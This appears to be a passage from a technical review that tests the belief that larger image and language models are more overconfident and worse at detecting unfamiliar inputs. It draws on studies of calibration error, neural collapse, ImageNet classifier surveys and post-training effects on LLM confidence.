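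This layout leaves a low-confidence area between the clusters, and Ben Ammar and colleagues point to another way collapse could help detection. As training proceeds, the features of unfamiliar inputs tend to become perpendicular to those of familiar ones. If an aeroplane's feature vector is perpendicular to every class average, it is also perpendicular to every class's output weights. Its logits are then all zero, apart from any constant terms, and with ten classes its MSP is only 0.1.

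They measured the first part of the pattern, the contraction of each class, on clean test images:

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\text{Tr}\left[\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{+}\right].$$

Here C is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features within classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class averages, and the plus sign denotes a pseudo-inverse, which exists even when the ordinary matrix inverse does not. Lower values of NC1 mean tighter and better separated classes. For example, with one feature and two classes centred on −1 and 1, the variance between classes is 1. If the standard deviation within each class is 0.5, NC1 is 0.25/2, or 0.125. Halving that standard deviation reduces NC1 to 0.031.

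Ben Ammar and colleagues divided the NC1 of the best small network by that of the widest one, so a ratio above 1 means collapse improved with width. The next table compares this ratio with the changes in MSP's AUROC.

| Architecture | NC1 ratio | Datasets on which MSP improved | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.88 | 3 of 6 | +1.0 points |
| Swin | 1.70 | 6 of 6 | +9.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.96 | 6 of 6 | +5.3 |
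| ViT | 2.32 | 2 of 6 | +0.4 |

Ben Ammar and colleagues conclude that width improves detection only when it also improves collapse. The evidence is weak for MSP. The ViT had the largest improvement in collapse but the smallest average gain in detection, which they attribute to its poor accuracy. The CNN became slightly less collapsed, yet MSP improved by 4 points on textures and 6 on iNaturalist. The conclusion fits the results for the maximum logit and energy better, since both improved in the ViT and mostly got worse in the CNN.

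A second measurement fits the MSP results more closely. When features have collapsed fully, nearly all their variation lies in about as many directions as there are classes. In the wide ResNet and Swin networks, the variation dropped sharply after the tenth direction, and these are the two architectures that improved on every dataset. In the CNN and the ViT, it tailed off gradually. But four architectures are too few to establish a rule, and none of these experiments varied the degree of collapse while holding everything else fixed. Better features might produce both the collapse and the improved detection.

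### Label noise and small images

The swapped labels limit how far these results apply to ordinary training. To fit a mislabelled image, a network must place its features near those of the wrong class, which spreads out the features of each true class. Ben Ammar and colleagues say this is why two detection methods based on distances between features often did no better than chance in the wide convolutional networks. Fitting wrong labels probably also lowers confidence on some familiar test images and so reduces MSP's AUROC. The widest ResNet-18 reached only about 75%, compared with 88% to 91% in Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD benchmark for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with its normal labels.

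Without the added label noise, the dip at the interpolation threshold would probably be shallower, because the error peak in double descent grows with label noise. The comparison between small and wide networks could also change, since wide networks would no longer use capacity to memorise wrong labels.

Ben Ammar and colleagues trained their transformers from scratch on CIFAR's 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels, although transformers usually need pretraining on much larger collections. Even the widest transformers misclassified more than 4% of their training images, whereas the wide convolutional networks misclassified fewer than 0.01%. The transformers had therefore memorised most of the wrong labels but had not quite reached a perfect fit, so their results are weaker evidence about networks far beyond the threshold than those of the CNN and the ResNet.

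## Comparisons of published image classifiers of different sizes

The controlled experiments covered only a few architectures, often trained on very small images. Published networks are much more varied. Anyone can download hundreds of ImageNet classifiers, with a few million to nearly a billion parameters, and measure their calibration and how well they detect new classes. However, large networks often differ from small ones in more than size.

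### Calibration within families

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. A family is a design published in several versions, mostly of different sizes, such as ViT (the vision transformer) or BiT (a set of ResNets pretrained on large labelled collections). Across families, they found no sign of the trend that Guo and colleagues' work had suggested in 2017, in which newer and more accurate networks were worse calibrated. The ViTs were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated networks.

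But within most families, the larger networks had slightly higher ECE. This is clearest for the BiT networks, because Minderer and colleagues report two sizes for each of three pretraining datasets.

| Pretraining images | ECE with 26 million parameters | ECE with 388 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 1.85% | 2.72% |
| 12.8 million | 1.82% | 3.11% |
| 300 million | 1.85% | 2.36% |

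The larger network's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.5 to 1.3 points higher for every dataset, while the amount of pretraining data had almost no effect on the smaller network's ECE. The comparison comes close to a controlled experiment on network size.

The figures in the table were measured after temperature scaling, which removes most of the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The remaining error is mainly uneven across confidence levels. For example, a network may be too confident about images it scores at 0.95 and not confident enough about those it scores at 0.60. The larger BiT network was therefore somewhat worse calibrated, but the table doesn't show that it was more overconfident on average, which is what the first link claims.

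The effect was also small compared with the gain in accuracy. Between BiT networks with 26 million and 937 million parameters, ECE rose by 0.9 points while the error rate fell by 8 points. Minderer and colleagues also considered a setting where a user can ignore a low-confidence prediction for a fixed penalty. The larger network gave a lower overall penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%.

One family, the ResNeXts pretrained on billions of social-media images with hashtags as labels, instead became both more accurate and better calibrated as they grew. Minderer and colleagues did not investigate why. They found that longer training, like greater size in other families, can make a network more accurate but worse calibrated. When they pretrained one BiT network for longer, its error fell from 23.2% to 17.6% and its ECE rose from 1.9% to 2.8%.

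### How the number of bins can reverse a trend

Differences in ECE of about one percentage point are small enough to depend on how ECE is measured. When a bin holds few images, its measured accuracy depends partly on chance, and these random errors don't cancel because ECE ignores the sign of each gap between accuracy and confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated network therefore has a measured ECE above zero, and using more bins raises it because each bin holds fewer images.

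Minderer and colleagues showed that this bias depends on accuracy. They derived it for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. In a bin with n images, the expected excess is

$$\frac{1}{n}\bigl(\text{Var}[A] + \text{Var}[C] - 2\,\text{Cov}[A, C]\bigr),$$

where A is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and C is the confidence. If the accuracy in the bin is a, then Var[A] is a(1 − a), which is largest at an accuracy of 50% and shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. The bias therefore tends to be smaller for more accurate networks.

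In an invented example using ordinary ECE, network A classifies 70% of images correctly and gives every image a confidence of 0.71, so its true ECE is 1%. Network B classifies 90% correctly and gives every image a confidence of 0.92, so its true ECE is 2%. The table shows the average ECE a researcher would measure by randomly assigning 40,000 test images to bins of equal size.

| Bins | Images per bin | Network A | Network B |
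|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,000 | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 400 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

With 10 bins, the more accurate network appears worse calibrated, which is correct. With 100 bins the two look almost the same, and with 1,000 the more accurate network wrongly appears better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues saw such a reversal in real BiT networks. After temperature scaling, ECE rose or fell almost linearly with the error rate, depending on the number of bins.

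Using very few bins can have the opposite effect and make the measured ECE too low, because errors cancel when a wide bin contains both overconfident and underconfident predictions. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins for their main results. With that many bins, random errors raise the measured ECE less for accurate networks, which are usually the larger ones. These errors therefore probably did not cause the rise in ECE with size and may have hidden part of it.

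### Correlations of either sign

A larger survey, *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), tested 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public collections and found no overall trend. The Spearman correlation between ECE and the number of parameters was close to zero, on a scale from −1 (the two rankings are opposite) to 1 (they are the same).

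Network size correlated strongly with ECE within many families, but the direction varied. ECE rose with size among ten convolutional networks of the DLA family (correlation 0.90) and fell with size among 28 transformers of the XCiT family (correlation −0.94). Larger networks tended to have lower ECE in 26 of the 43 groups that Galil and colleagues list, and higher ECE in the other 17.

Many of these groups are too small for their correlations to be more than weak evidence of a trend. Even with no real trend, the ECEs of four networks will consistently rise or consistently fall with network size one time in twelve. Five of the groups have only four or five members and a correlation of at least 0.9 or at most -0.9. A rank correlation also doesn't measure how much ECE changes. It is the same for a family whose ECE rises steadily from 2.0% to 2.1% as for one whose ECE rises steadily from 2% to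 10%.

The results for ViT suggest that training recipes explain some of the disagreement. Galil and colleagues divided the ViTs by whether their training recipe gave unusually good uncertainty estimates. ECE tended to rise with size among the 31 networks whose recipes did (a correlation of 0.67) and to fall among the other 26 (−0.41). Both groups had the same basic architecture, so the effect of size on ECE seems to depend on how the network is trained.

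The two surveys' results are more similar than their headline findings suggest. Galil and colleagues also found that ECE rose with size in BiT (0.85) and fell in the ResNeXts with hashtag pretraining (−0.80). The smaller survey did not include most of the other families in theirs.

A change in ECE with network size doesn't show whether larger networks are more overconfident, because underconfidence also raises ECE. Most networks in Minderer and colleagues' survey were slightly overconfident on ImageNet, but one family of EfficientNets was strongly underconfident, probably because of label smoothing. If ECE rises with size in such a family, the larger networks may be more underconfident, contrary to the popular belief that they are more overconfident.

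### Covariate shift and new classes

Minderer and colleagues also tested their networks on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur and pixelation, at five levels of severity. As the damage increased, accuracy fell and ECE rose in nearly every family, but both usually changed more slowly in larger networks. As a result, the trend with size reversed in most families, and the larger networks were better calibrated on badly damaged images.

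This result concerns covariate shift, where the correct class is still one of the network's classes, so it does not necessarily extend to other unfamiliar inputs. A larger network can improve its calibration on blurred images of dogs by recognising more of them, but it cannot improve this way on images of aeroplanes if all its classes are animals. The invented figures below illustrate this difference.

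| Images | Small network: accuracy | Small network: confidence | Large network: accuracy | Large network: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, known classes | 76% | 77% | 84% | 86% |
| Blurred, known classes | 40% | 55% | 65% | 72% |
| New classes | 0% | 50% | 0% | 60% |

The large network is more confident than the smaller one on blurred images, but it is also better calibrated, with a gap between confidence and accuracy of 7 points instead of 15. It does worse on new classes, where any confidence is misplaced. A study that tested only blurred images would therefore be misleading about how the network handles new classes.

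The confusion can also lower the scores of large networks. If a benchmark counts blurred dogs as unfamiliar, a network that correctly recognises them with high confidence gets a lower AUROC. Li and colleagues make a similar objection to using a classifier's confidence to detect covariate shift. Designers build networks to keep their predictions the same under such changes. Convolutional networks, for instance, are meant to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. The better a network achieves this, the less its confidence indicates that the image has changed.

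### Detecting new classes at different levels of difficulty

In the early 2020s, several studies linked better classifiers to better detection of new classes. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, trace this view partly to Vaze and colleagues, who found a significant correlation between accuracy on known classes and recognition of unknown ones. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan among the evidence that larger networks and more pretraining data reliably improve results on detection benchmarks.

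The broadest test of this view is *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), the companion to the 523-model survey. It compared 525 ImageNet classifiers using MSP as the main detection score. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection that includes the standard 1,000 classes. Galil et al. removed those classes and any that overlapped with them, such as "bear", which includes the standard class "brown bear".

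They then built a separate test for each network:

1. For each new class, average the network's MSP over 150 images.
2. Sort the classes from the lowest average to the highest.
3. Form every possible group of 1,000 neighbouring classes in this order.
4. Choose 11 groups at equal intervals, from the one with the lowest confidence (severity 0) to the one with the highest (severity 10).
5. Measure the AUROC for each group on 50 other images per class.

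Severity 5 is the median difficulty for each network, and severity 10 uses the unfamiliar classes on which that network is most confident. Every network's AUROC fell as severity increased, to near chance at severity 10.

Larger networks generally did better. At severity 5, the correlation between the number of parameters and AUROC was 0.45 over all networks, 0.91 among the ViTs and 0.79 among the ResNets. A few families had strong negative correlations, including −0.94 for Twins, a transformer design, and −0.85 for Res2Net, a variant of ResNet. Galil and colleagues caution that most families have too few members to support specific conclusions.

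Accuracy predicted AUROC better than size did. Its correlation with AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.73 at severities 0 to 8, but accuracy was much less informative for the hardest classes. The correlation was also weaker among the most accurate fifth of the networks, at 0.34 to 0.43, though some weakening is expected because these networks differ so little in accuracy. In that group, the best predictor was how well MSP separated a network's correct predictions from its errors on familiar images.

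Tailoring the test to each network avoids favouring one of them, but it makes direct comparisons harder, because two networks at severity 5 are tested on different classes. Galil and colleagues argue that a comparison is still valid at severity 10, where each network is tested on the classes that are hardest for it. If network A does better on its hardest classes than network B does on B's, A must also do better than B on B's hardest classes, because no classes are harder for A than its own hardest.

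The argument has a small gap. The test defines difficulty by average confidence, but AUROC depends on the whole distribution, so a group of new classes with higher average confidence can be easier to detect. Suppose every familiar image scores 0.60. A group of new classes whose images all score 0.59 has an AUROC of 100%. Another group, with half its images at 0.95 and half at 0.15, has a lower average of 0.55 but an AUROC of only 50%.

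The first step of the procedure computes a network's mean MSP on each of thousands of new classes. Galil and colleagues used these averages only to sort the classes. They could also have compared them across network sizes to test the second link directly, namely whether larger networks are more confident on unfamiliar images.

### Calibration and detection in the same families

The two surveys by Galil and colleagues cover nearly the same networks, so their results can be combined to test the third link, from overconfidence to poor detection. The next table does this for seven families. In the middle column, a positive number means larger networks were worse calibrated. In the last column, a positive number means they detected new classes better.

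| Family | Size and ECE | Size and detection of new classes |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | +0.67 | +0.91 |
| EfficientNetV2 | +0.47 | +0.89 |
| EfficientNet | +0.29 | +0.47 |
| ResNet | −0.03 | +0.79 |
| Swin | −0.26 | +0.94 |
| Res2Net | −0.60 | −0.85 |
| Twins | −0.89 | −0.94 |

In the three families where ECE rose with size (positive numbers in the middle column), larger networks detected new classes better (positive numbers in the last column). If poor calibration led to poor detection, they should have detected them worse. In Res2Net and Twins, larger networks were better calibrated but worse at detection.

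This comparison is only suggestive. The calibration survey includes just six Swin and six Twins networks, the two surveys may have grouped some networks differently, and ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. But the comparison is consistent with the detector's arithmetic, because calibration on familiar images doesn't limit how well the scores separate them from unfamiliar ones. An engineer who chose the best calibrated Twins network would probably get one of the worst detectors in the family.

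### How accuracy raises AUROC

Part of the link between accuracy and detection is automatic, because misclassified familiar images tend to have low MSPs and a more accurate network has fewer of them. If a is the network's accuracy on familiar data, then

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}},$$

where the two terms on the right compare unfamiliar images with correctly classified and misclassified familiar images respectively.

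If these two AUROCs are 85% and 55%, the overall AUROC is 76% at an accuracy of 70% and 79% at an accuracy of 80%. This three-point gain requires no change in how the network scores unfamiliar images. A larger network may therefore appear to be a better detector simply because it is a better classifier. The gain is useful in practice, because a detector has to deal with all familiar images, but it doesn't mean that the network has become less confident about new classes.

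Krumpl and colleagues report the two components separately for this reason. They point out that a good detector should do well on both, since otherwise its scores may mostly reflect whether a prediction is correct. Size comparisons rarely separate the components, and a rise in the combined AUROC cannot show whether a larger network has learned more about what its known classes look like or has merely made fewer mistakes.

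### The same network with different training

To find out how much training matters, Krumpl and colleagues collected 56 networks with the same architecture, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. Some methods altered the images, for example by blending two photographs (MixUp) or pasting part of one into another (CutMix). Others used deliberately misleading images, contrastive learning, or newer recipes with longer schedules and more regularisation. The researchers tested 21 detection scores, including MSP, on eight sets of unfamiliar images.

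Detection, averaged over all the scores, first improved with accuracy and then got slightly worse. The correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 for networks up to the original recipe's accuracy of 76.2%, and −0.08 for those above it. Over all 56 networks, which were the same size, the correlation was 0.04, so accuracy barely predicted detection.

Most of the networks below 76.2% had trained on misleading images, so the rise may largely reflect how they were trained. The fall is also very weak. Krumpl and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but even their coefficient of 0.04 reaches significance, which would require thousands of data points. They apparently counted each combination of network, score and dataset as a separate data point. There are 9,408 combinations, and they are far from independent because each network appears in 168 of them.

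The effect also depended on the score. The initial rise was steep for MSP. The later fall was large for ReAct and SCALE, two methods that modify the network's internal activations, but negligible or absent for some others. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the fall to heavy regularisation such as MixUp and CutMix, which narrowed the range of the maximum logits and increased the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

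In a smaller example, Galil and colleagues compare three versions of ResNet-50. One had standard training, one had semi-supervised training with additional images, and one came from CLIP, a system that learns to match pictures with text. The CLIP version was the best detector up to severity 6 and the worst at higher severities. Its score was the similarity between an image and a class name, rather than MSP, so the training was not the only difference.

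These results make it risky to attribute a difference between two published networks to their size. If one network has 25 million parameters and an old training recipe, and another has 300 million and a new one, the recipe alone could improve or worsen detection. Comparing networks within a family reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because developers often adjust regularisation or pretraining for each size.

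Krumpl and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and capacity helped to produce the correlation between accuracy and detection in earlier surveys. If so, the correlation arose partly because larger networks detect unfamiliar inputs better for reasons other than accuracy. Their data cannot confirm this because all 56 networks are the same size. Their correlation also measures something slightly different from that of the survey of 525 networks, since they averaged over 21 scores and the survey relied mainly on MSP.

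### How far scale helps

Li and colleagues examined whether greater scale could eventually solve the problem. They compared twelve networks of different sizes and pretraining methods, up to the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a very large set of unlabeled internet images. The task was to distinguish ImageNet photographs from those in ImageNet-OOD, a dataset of new classes that are hard to tell from the familiar ones.

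For each network, they first estimated an upper limit on how well unfamiliar images could be detected. They trained a linear classifier on the features from the layer before the output to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, using examples of both. A real detector cannot be trained this way because the unfamiliar images are unknown in advance. They treated the classifier's remaining error as irreducible, reasoning that the network's features do not distinguish those images.

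The limit rose slowly with scale, and even for the largest network it was more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC. The best of six practical scores, among them MSP, fell well below the limit at every scale. Li and colleagues closed much of this gap by using the unfamiliar images to choose which features a distance-based score should consider. Large networks therefore contain useful information that ordinary detection scores do not use.

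"Irreducible" is a little too strong. The limit applies only to linear classifiers using the features of one network. A more flexible classifier might separate some of the remaining images, and another network could have better features. The twelve networks also differed in pretraining data and method as well as in size, so the improvement isn't due to size alone. Even so, the result is evidence against the simple form of the popular belief, because detection of difficult new classes did not get worse as networks grew. But it improved too slowly for scale to be a complete solution.

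### Flaws in the test images

The choice of unfamiliar images can make detection appear to depend on network size when it does not. ImageNet-O is the clearest example. It includes only photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, so it is biased against that network. Suppose that two equally good networks each misclassify 100 of 1,000 unfamiliar photographs with high confidence, and that 40 of these are the same for both. On a dataset of the first network's 100 failures, the first network would fail on all 100 and the second on only 40.

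In the survey by Galil and colleagues, ResNet-50 did worse on ImageNet-O than all 524 other networks. ResNet-50 is also often the small network in comparisons of size, as in Lu and colleagues' experiment, so any larger network will seem to be an improvement.

ImageNet-A, which contains difficult photographs of known classes, has the same flaw, because its creators also selected images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Minderer and colleagues included it in their tests of covariate shift. But the reversal they found on ImageNet-C doesn't depend on this selection, because nobody chose the damaged images based on one network's errors.

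Tests based on ImageNet-21k have a different weakness. Many published networks, including most of the best ViTs, were pretrained on that collection, so they have already seen labelled examples of the test classes, even though those classes are missing from their final list of 1,000. Galil and colleagues compared otherwise identical networks with and without this pretraining and found that it improved detection, especially at severities 0 to 3. Some of that gain may come from generally better features, and some from having seen the test classes before. Krumpl and colleagues avoided the problem by using only networks trained on the standard 1,000 classes.

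Other new classes are so close to known ones that failing to detect them is little evidence about confidence. The viceroy butterfly looks almost exactly like the monarch, one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and differs mainly in a black line across its hindwing. Every network in the survey classified more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. Galil and colleagues kept such classes as extremely hard cases but let users leave them out, because in some applications the mistake wouldn't matter.

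Few classes are as hard for every network as the viceroy. Most of the new classes appeared at every severity level for at least one network, so a class that is hard for one network may be easy for another. A benchmark with a fixed list of "near" and "far" classes can therefore unintentionally favour some networks. A size comparison is more convincing when the same trend appears on several sets of images chosen without using any of the networks under test.

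## Language models of different sizes as classifiers and detectors

The belief about large networks comes from image classifiers trained many times on the same labelled images. Developers instead pretrain large language models to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, which produces a base model, and then usually post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Size and post-training can both change a model's confidence, so a fair test has to separate their effects.

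### From next-token probabilities to a confidence score

A language model computes one logit for every token (a word or part of a word) in a vocabulary of many thousands, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. To use the model as a classifier, an engineer can list the possible answers as A, B, C and D and read off the probabilities of those four tokens. Suppose they are 0.30, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and the remaining 0.60 goes to other tokens such as "The". Dividing each of the four by their sum, 0.40, gives 0.75, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.025, so the MSP is 0.75. Applying softmax to the four logits alone gives the same result.

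A text classifier with its own output layer, like the image networks, must divide all its probability among the listed classes. Engineers build one by adding a layer with one logit per class to a pretrained model such as BERT and training it on labelled examples. A language model answering a question with four options can put most of its probability on other tokens, which might be a sign that no option fits, but rescaling the four options' probabilities to sum to one discards that sign.

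The format of a reply also affects how useful its token probabilities are. Post-trained models often begin with "Sure" or "Certainly", so their first token may reveal little about the answer. For reasoning models, which write out their working first, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) uses the probability of the final answer label. The working often already contains the answer, so the label may get a probability near 1 even if the reasoning was poor.

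### Calibration of base models

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that larger versions of the T5 language model, with up to 11 billion parameters, were usually more accurate and better calibrated at answering questions. It contrasted this result with Guo and colleagues' image networks and suggested that the amount of training data doesn't limit language models in the same way. That suggestion fits Carrell and colleagues' experiment, in which networks stayed well calibrated as long as they were trained on fresh images.

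*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The models had the same architecture and training set-up, so this was close to a controlled experiment on size. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the ECE of the chosen answer fell as model size increased in almost all cases. Showing the models a few solved examples also lowered it. But across the tasks in BIG Bench, a large collection of tests, accuracy and calibration had no noticeable correlation.

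*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* explains why pretraining should produce calibrated models. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence. Lowering its confidence on all of them would reduce its cross-entropy loss on new text, and pretraining should make this easy improvement, provided the model can predict how confident it will be. An image network that has memorised its training set does not get this correction.

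To test this theory, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models that answered without step-by-step reasoning were well calibrated at nearly every size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, so making the smallest model larger could do little to improve its calibration.

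*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) studied free text generation with a different measure, which compares a model's uncertainty about its own text with its loss on human text. The paper's theory predicts that making a model ten times as large reduces calibration error by about half on programming solutions, but by only about a fifth on stories. The measured trends were fairly close to these predictions.

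Models trained further on a small labelled set can behave more like the image networks. In *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (2023), the large version of XLM-R, a multilingual text encoder, had a higher ECE than the base version on two tests: 21.6% against 12.4% on one, and 20.3% against 14.8% on the other. The paper nevertheless states that calibration improves with size.

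### What post-training does to confidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect of post-training on calibration widely known. On part of MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects, the pretrained GPT-4 was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration much worse. The post-trained version was made from the pretrained one, so size cannot explain the difference.

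Some post-training methods reward a model for good answers instead of fitting probabilities to observed text. Suppose answer A earns a reward of 1 70% of the time and answer B earns it the other 30%. A model that chooses A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 gets an average reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but one that always chooses A averages 0.70. The reward therefore favours putting all the probability on one answer, even when it is uncertain which answer is right.

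*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. It found that the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers with cross-entropy were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. But fine-tuning with cross-entropy can also harm calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction tuning made models visibly overconfident on MMLU, regardless of the dataset used for tuning.

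Kadavath and colleagues also tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. These models looked badly calibrated, but dividing their logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. Most of the excess confidence apparently came from the scale of the logits, as in Guo and colleagues' ResNet, so the overconfidence should do little harm to detection.

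### Two sizes before and after post-training

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared two model sizes from each of three families on MMLU. The post-trained models in the table answered in their usual chat format.

| Model and parameters | Base: accuracy | Base: ECE | Post-trained: accuracy | Post-trained: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
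| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62.8% | 6.6% | 69.1% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74.0% | 5.7% | 79.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 67.7% | 4.3% | 73.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 81.4% | 4.0% | 83.2% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 49.5% | 6.2% | 58.1% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73.0% | 10.3% | 74.5% | 24.5% |

Post-training raised ECE in all six models, by an average of 22 points in the smaller ones and 10 points in the larger ones. The overall average increase was 16 points, and about 13 of those remained when the models answered without the chat format. Size had little effect on the calibration of the base models, except in Gemma, where the larger model was worse calibrated. After post-training, the larger model had the lower ECE in every family.

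The larger models were not clearly less confident, though. If all the ECE after post-training is overconfidence, then average confidence is accuracy plus ECE. That gives 86% and 90% for the smaller and larger Llama, 97% for both Qwen3 models, and about 100% and 99% for the smaller and larger Gemma. The larger models had lower ECE mainly because they were right more often. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* similarly reports that, among overconfident models, calibration error had little relation to accuracy, except that a more accurate model has less room for overconfidence.

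Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say their ECE covers all four options, but the figures seem to be for the chosen option only. A model that always put all its probability on one option and was right 58% of the time would have an ECE of 21% over all four, half the figure they report for the smaller Gemma. When they asked models to state their confidence in words or percentages, post-trained models were again worse calibrated than base models.

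*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that post-training raised ECE from 1.7% to 26.4% in the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo and from 1.8% to 26.2% in the smaller Llama 3.1. On 22,267 factual questions about obscure people and things, base models made only 38 to 104 high-confidence errors. They gave low probabilities when the subject was unfamiliar, whereas post-trained models gave invented answers probabilities of at least 0.95. This is evidence that post-training raises confidence on unfamiliar material even when model size stays the same.

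Post-training usually worsens calibration, but the effect depends on the model and the test. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models of various sizes had lower ECE than their base versions and were better at separating correct answers from errors. This contradicts the Qwen3 results in the table, perhaps because the studies used different questions or ways of measuring confidence. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which tested how well models sort user requests by purpose, instruction tuning worsened calibration in five of eight model pairs and improved it in three. It roughly halved ECE in the Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

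### What counts as unfamiliar text

An aeroplane is unfamiliar to an animal classifier because no training image had that label. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) considers it very difficult, if not impossible, to define unfamiliar inputs in general for a base language model. The model generates text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, and its training data may cover almost any subject and are too vast for anyone to say precisely what is missing. *LUNA* (2023) adds that the boundaries between tasks are unclear.

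Outsiders can't search the training data of many models. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, an entry on GPT-4 in an index of developers' transparency, lists details of the model's training data as undisclosed. Developers can also include benchmark data in training deliberately. OpenAI's report states that GPT-4's pretraining included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

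Researchers therefore usually define unfamiliarity relative to a particular task. If a bank's system sorts requests about transfers, a question about an account balance belongs to a new class, even though the model's pretraining data probably included many such questions. The detector has to flag requests that fall outside the task, whether or not the model was trained on similar text. The same complication affects image networks whose pretraining data included the test classes.

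Adding "none of the above" to the options is a simple remedy that works with the format of language models but not of ordinary classifiers. Kadavath and colleagues tried this by replacing the last option in MMLU questions with it. Accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. Showing it solved examples didn't remove the bias. Good calibration among listed answers therefore doesn't mean a model can recognise when none of them is right.

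### Detection with fine-tuned text classifiers

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained models to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They then tested whether MSP could distinguish these reviews from five other kinds of text, including newsgroup posts and picture captions. The false-alarm rate in the table is the share of film reviews that the detector rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar texts.

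| Model | Mean AUROC | Mean false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (ignores word order) | 54.2% | 88.4% |
| Convolutional network with GloVe word vectors | 72.5% | 63.1% |
| DistilBERT | 83.1% | 42.5% |
| BERT Base | 88.1% | 33.0% |
| BERT Large | 88.4% | 30.5% |
| RoBERTa (large version) | 88.7% | 43.0% |

The simplest model was one of the worst detectors, with an AUROC of only 17% on newsgroup posts, far below chance. Among the pretrained models, BERT Base did much better than DistilBERT, a smaller version trained to imitate BERT. BERT Large did about as well as BERT Base, with a higher AUROC on one dataset, a lower one on two and the same on the other two.

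RoBERTa resembles BERT Large but was pretrained on more data. Its mean AUROC was about the same, but it rejected many more film reviews at the strict threshold. When Hendrycks and colleagues warn that bigger models are not always better, they are referring to how much accuracy models lose on shifted data. Their detection results show no harm from size.

### Detection across LLaMA sizes

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested much larger models from Meta's LLaMA family in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* They used the probability of the first token of each class name, such as "posi" for "positive", and renamed classes whose names began with the same token. In the far OOD tests, the unfamiliar texts came from other datasets. In the near OOD tests, they were requests from the same field, banking or travel, but of types missing from the class list. The table gives MSP's AUROC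 for the base models without further training.

| Familiar text | Test | 7 billion | 13 billion | 30 billion | 65 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Far | 90.5% | 93.9% | 88.1% | 77.6% |
| Newsgroup posts | Far | 44.1% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 61.6% |
| Banking requests | Near | 72.0% | 73.9% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Travel requests | Near | 58.4% | 63.9% | 65.0% | 73.9% |

The largest model was the best at both near tests but the worst when the familiar texts were film reviews. With the threshold set to accept 95% of reviews, the share of unfamiliar texts that also passed rose from 32% for the smallest model to 62% for the largest. This is one of the few published results in which a larger model is clearly a worse MSP detector.

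This result is weak evidence that larger models are too confident, because the prompt named neither the task nor the classes. Given a review and the heading "Output", a base model may well continue with something other than "positive" or "negative". Liu and colleagues attribute MSP's poor results partly to the models' difficulty in producing class names. The improvement in the near tests is uncertain for the same reason.

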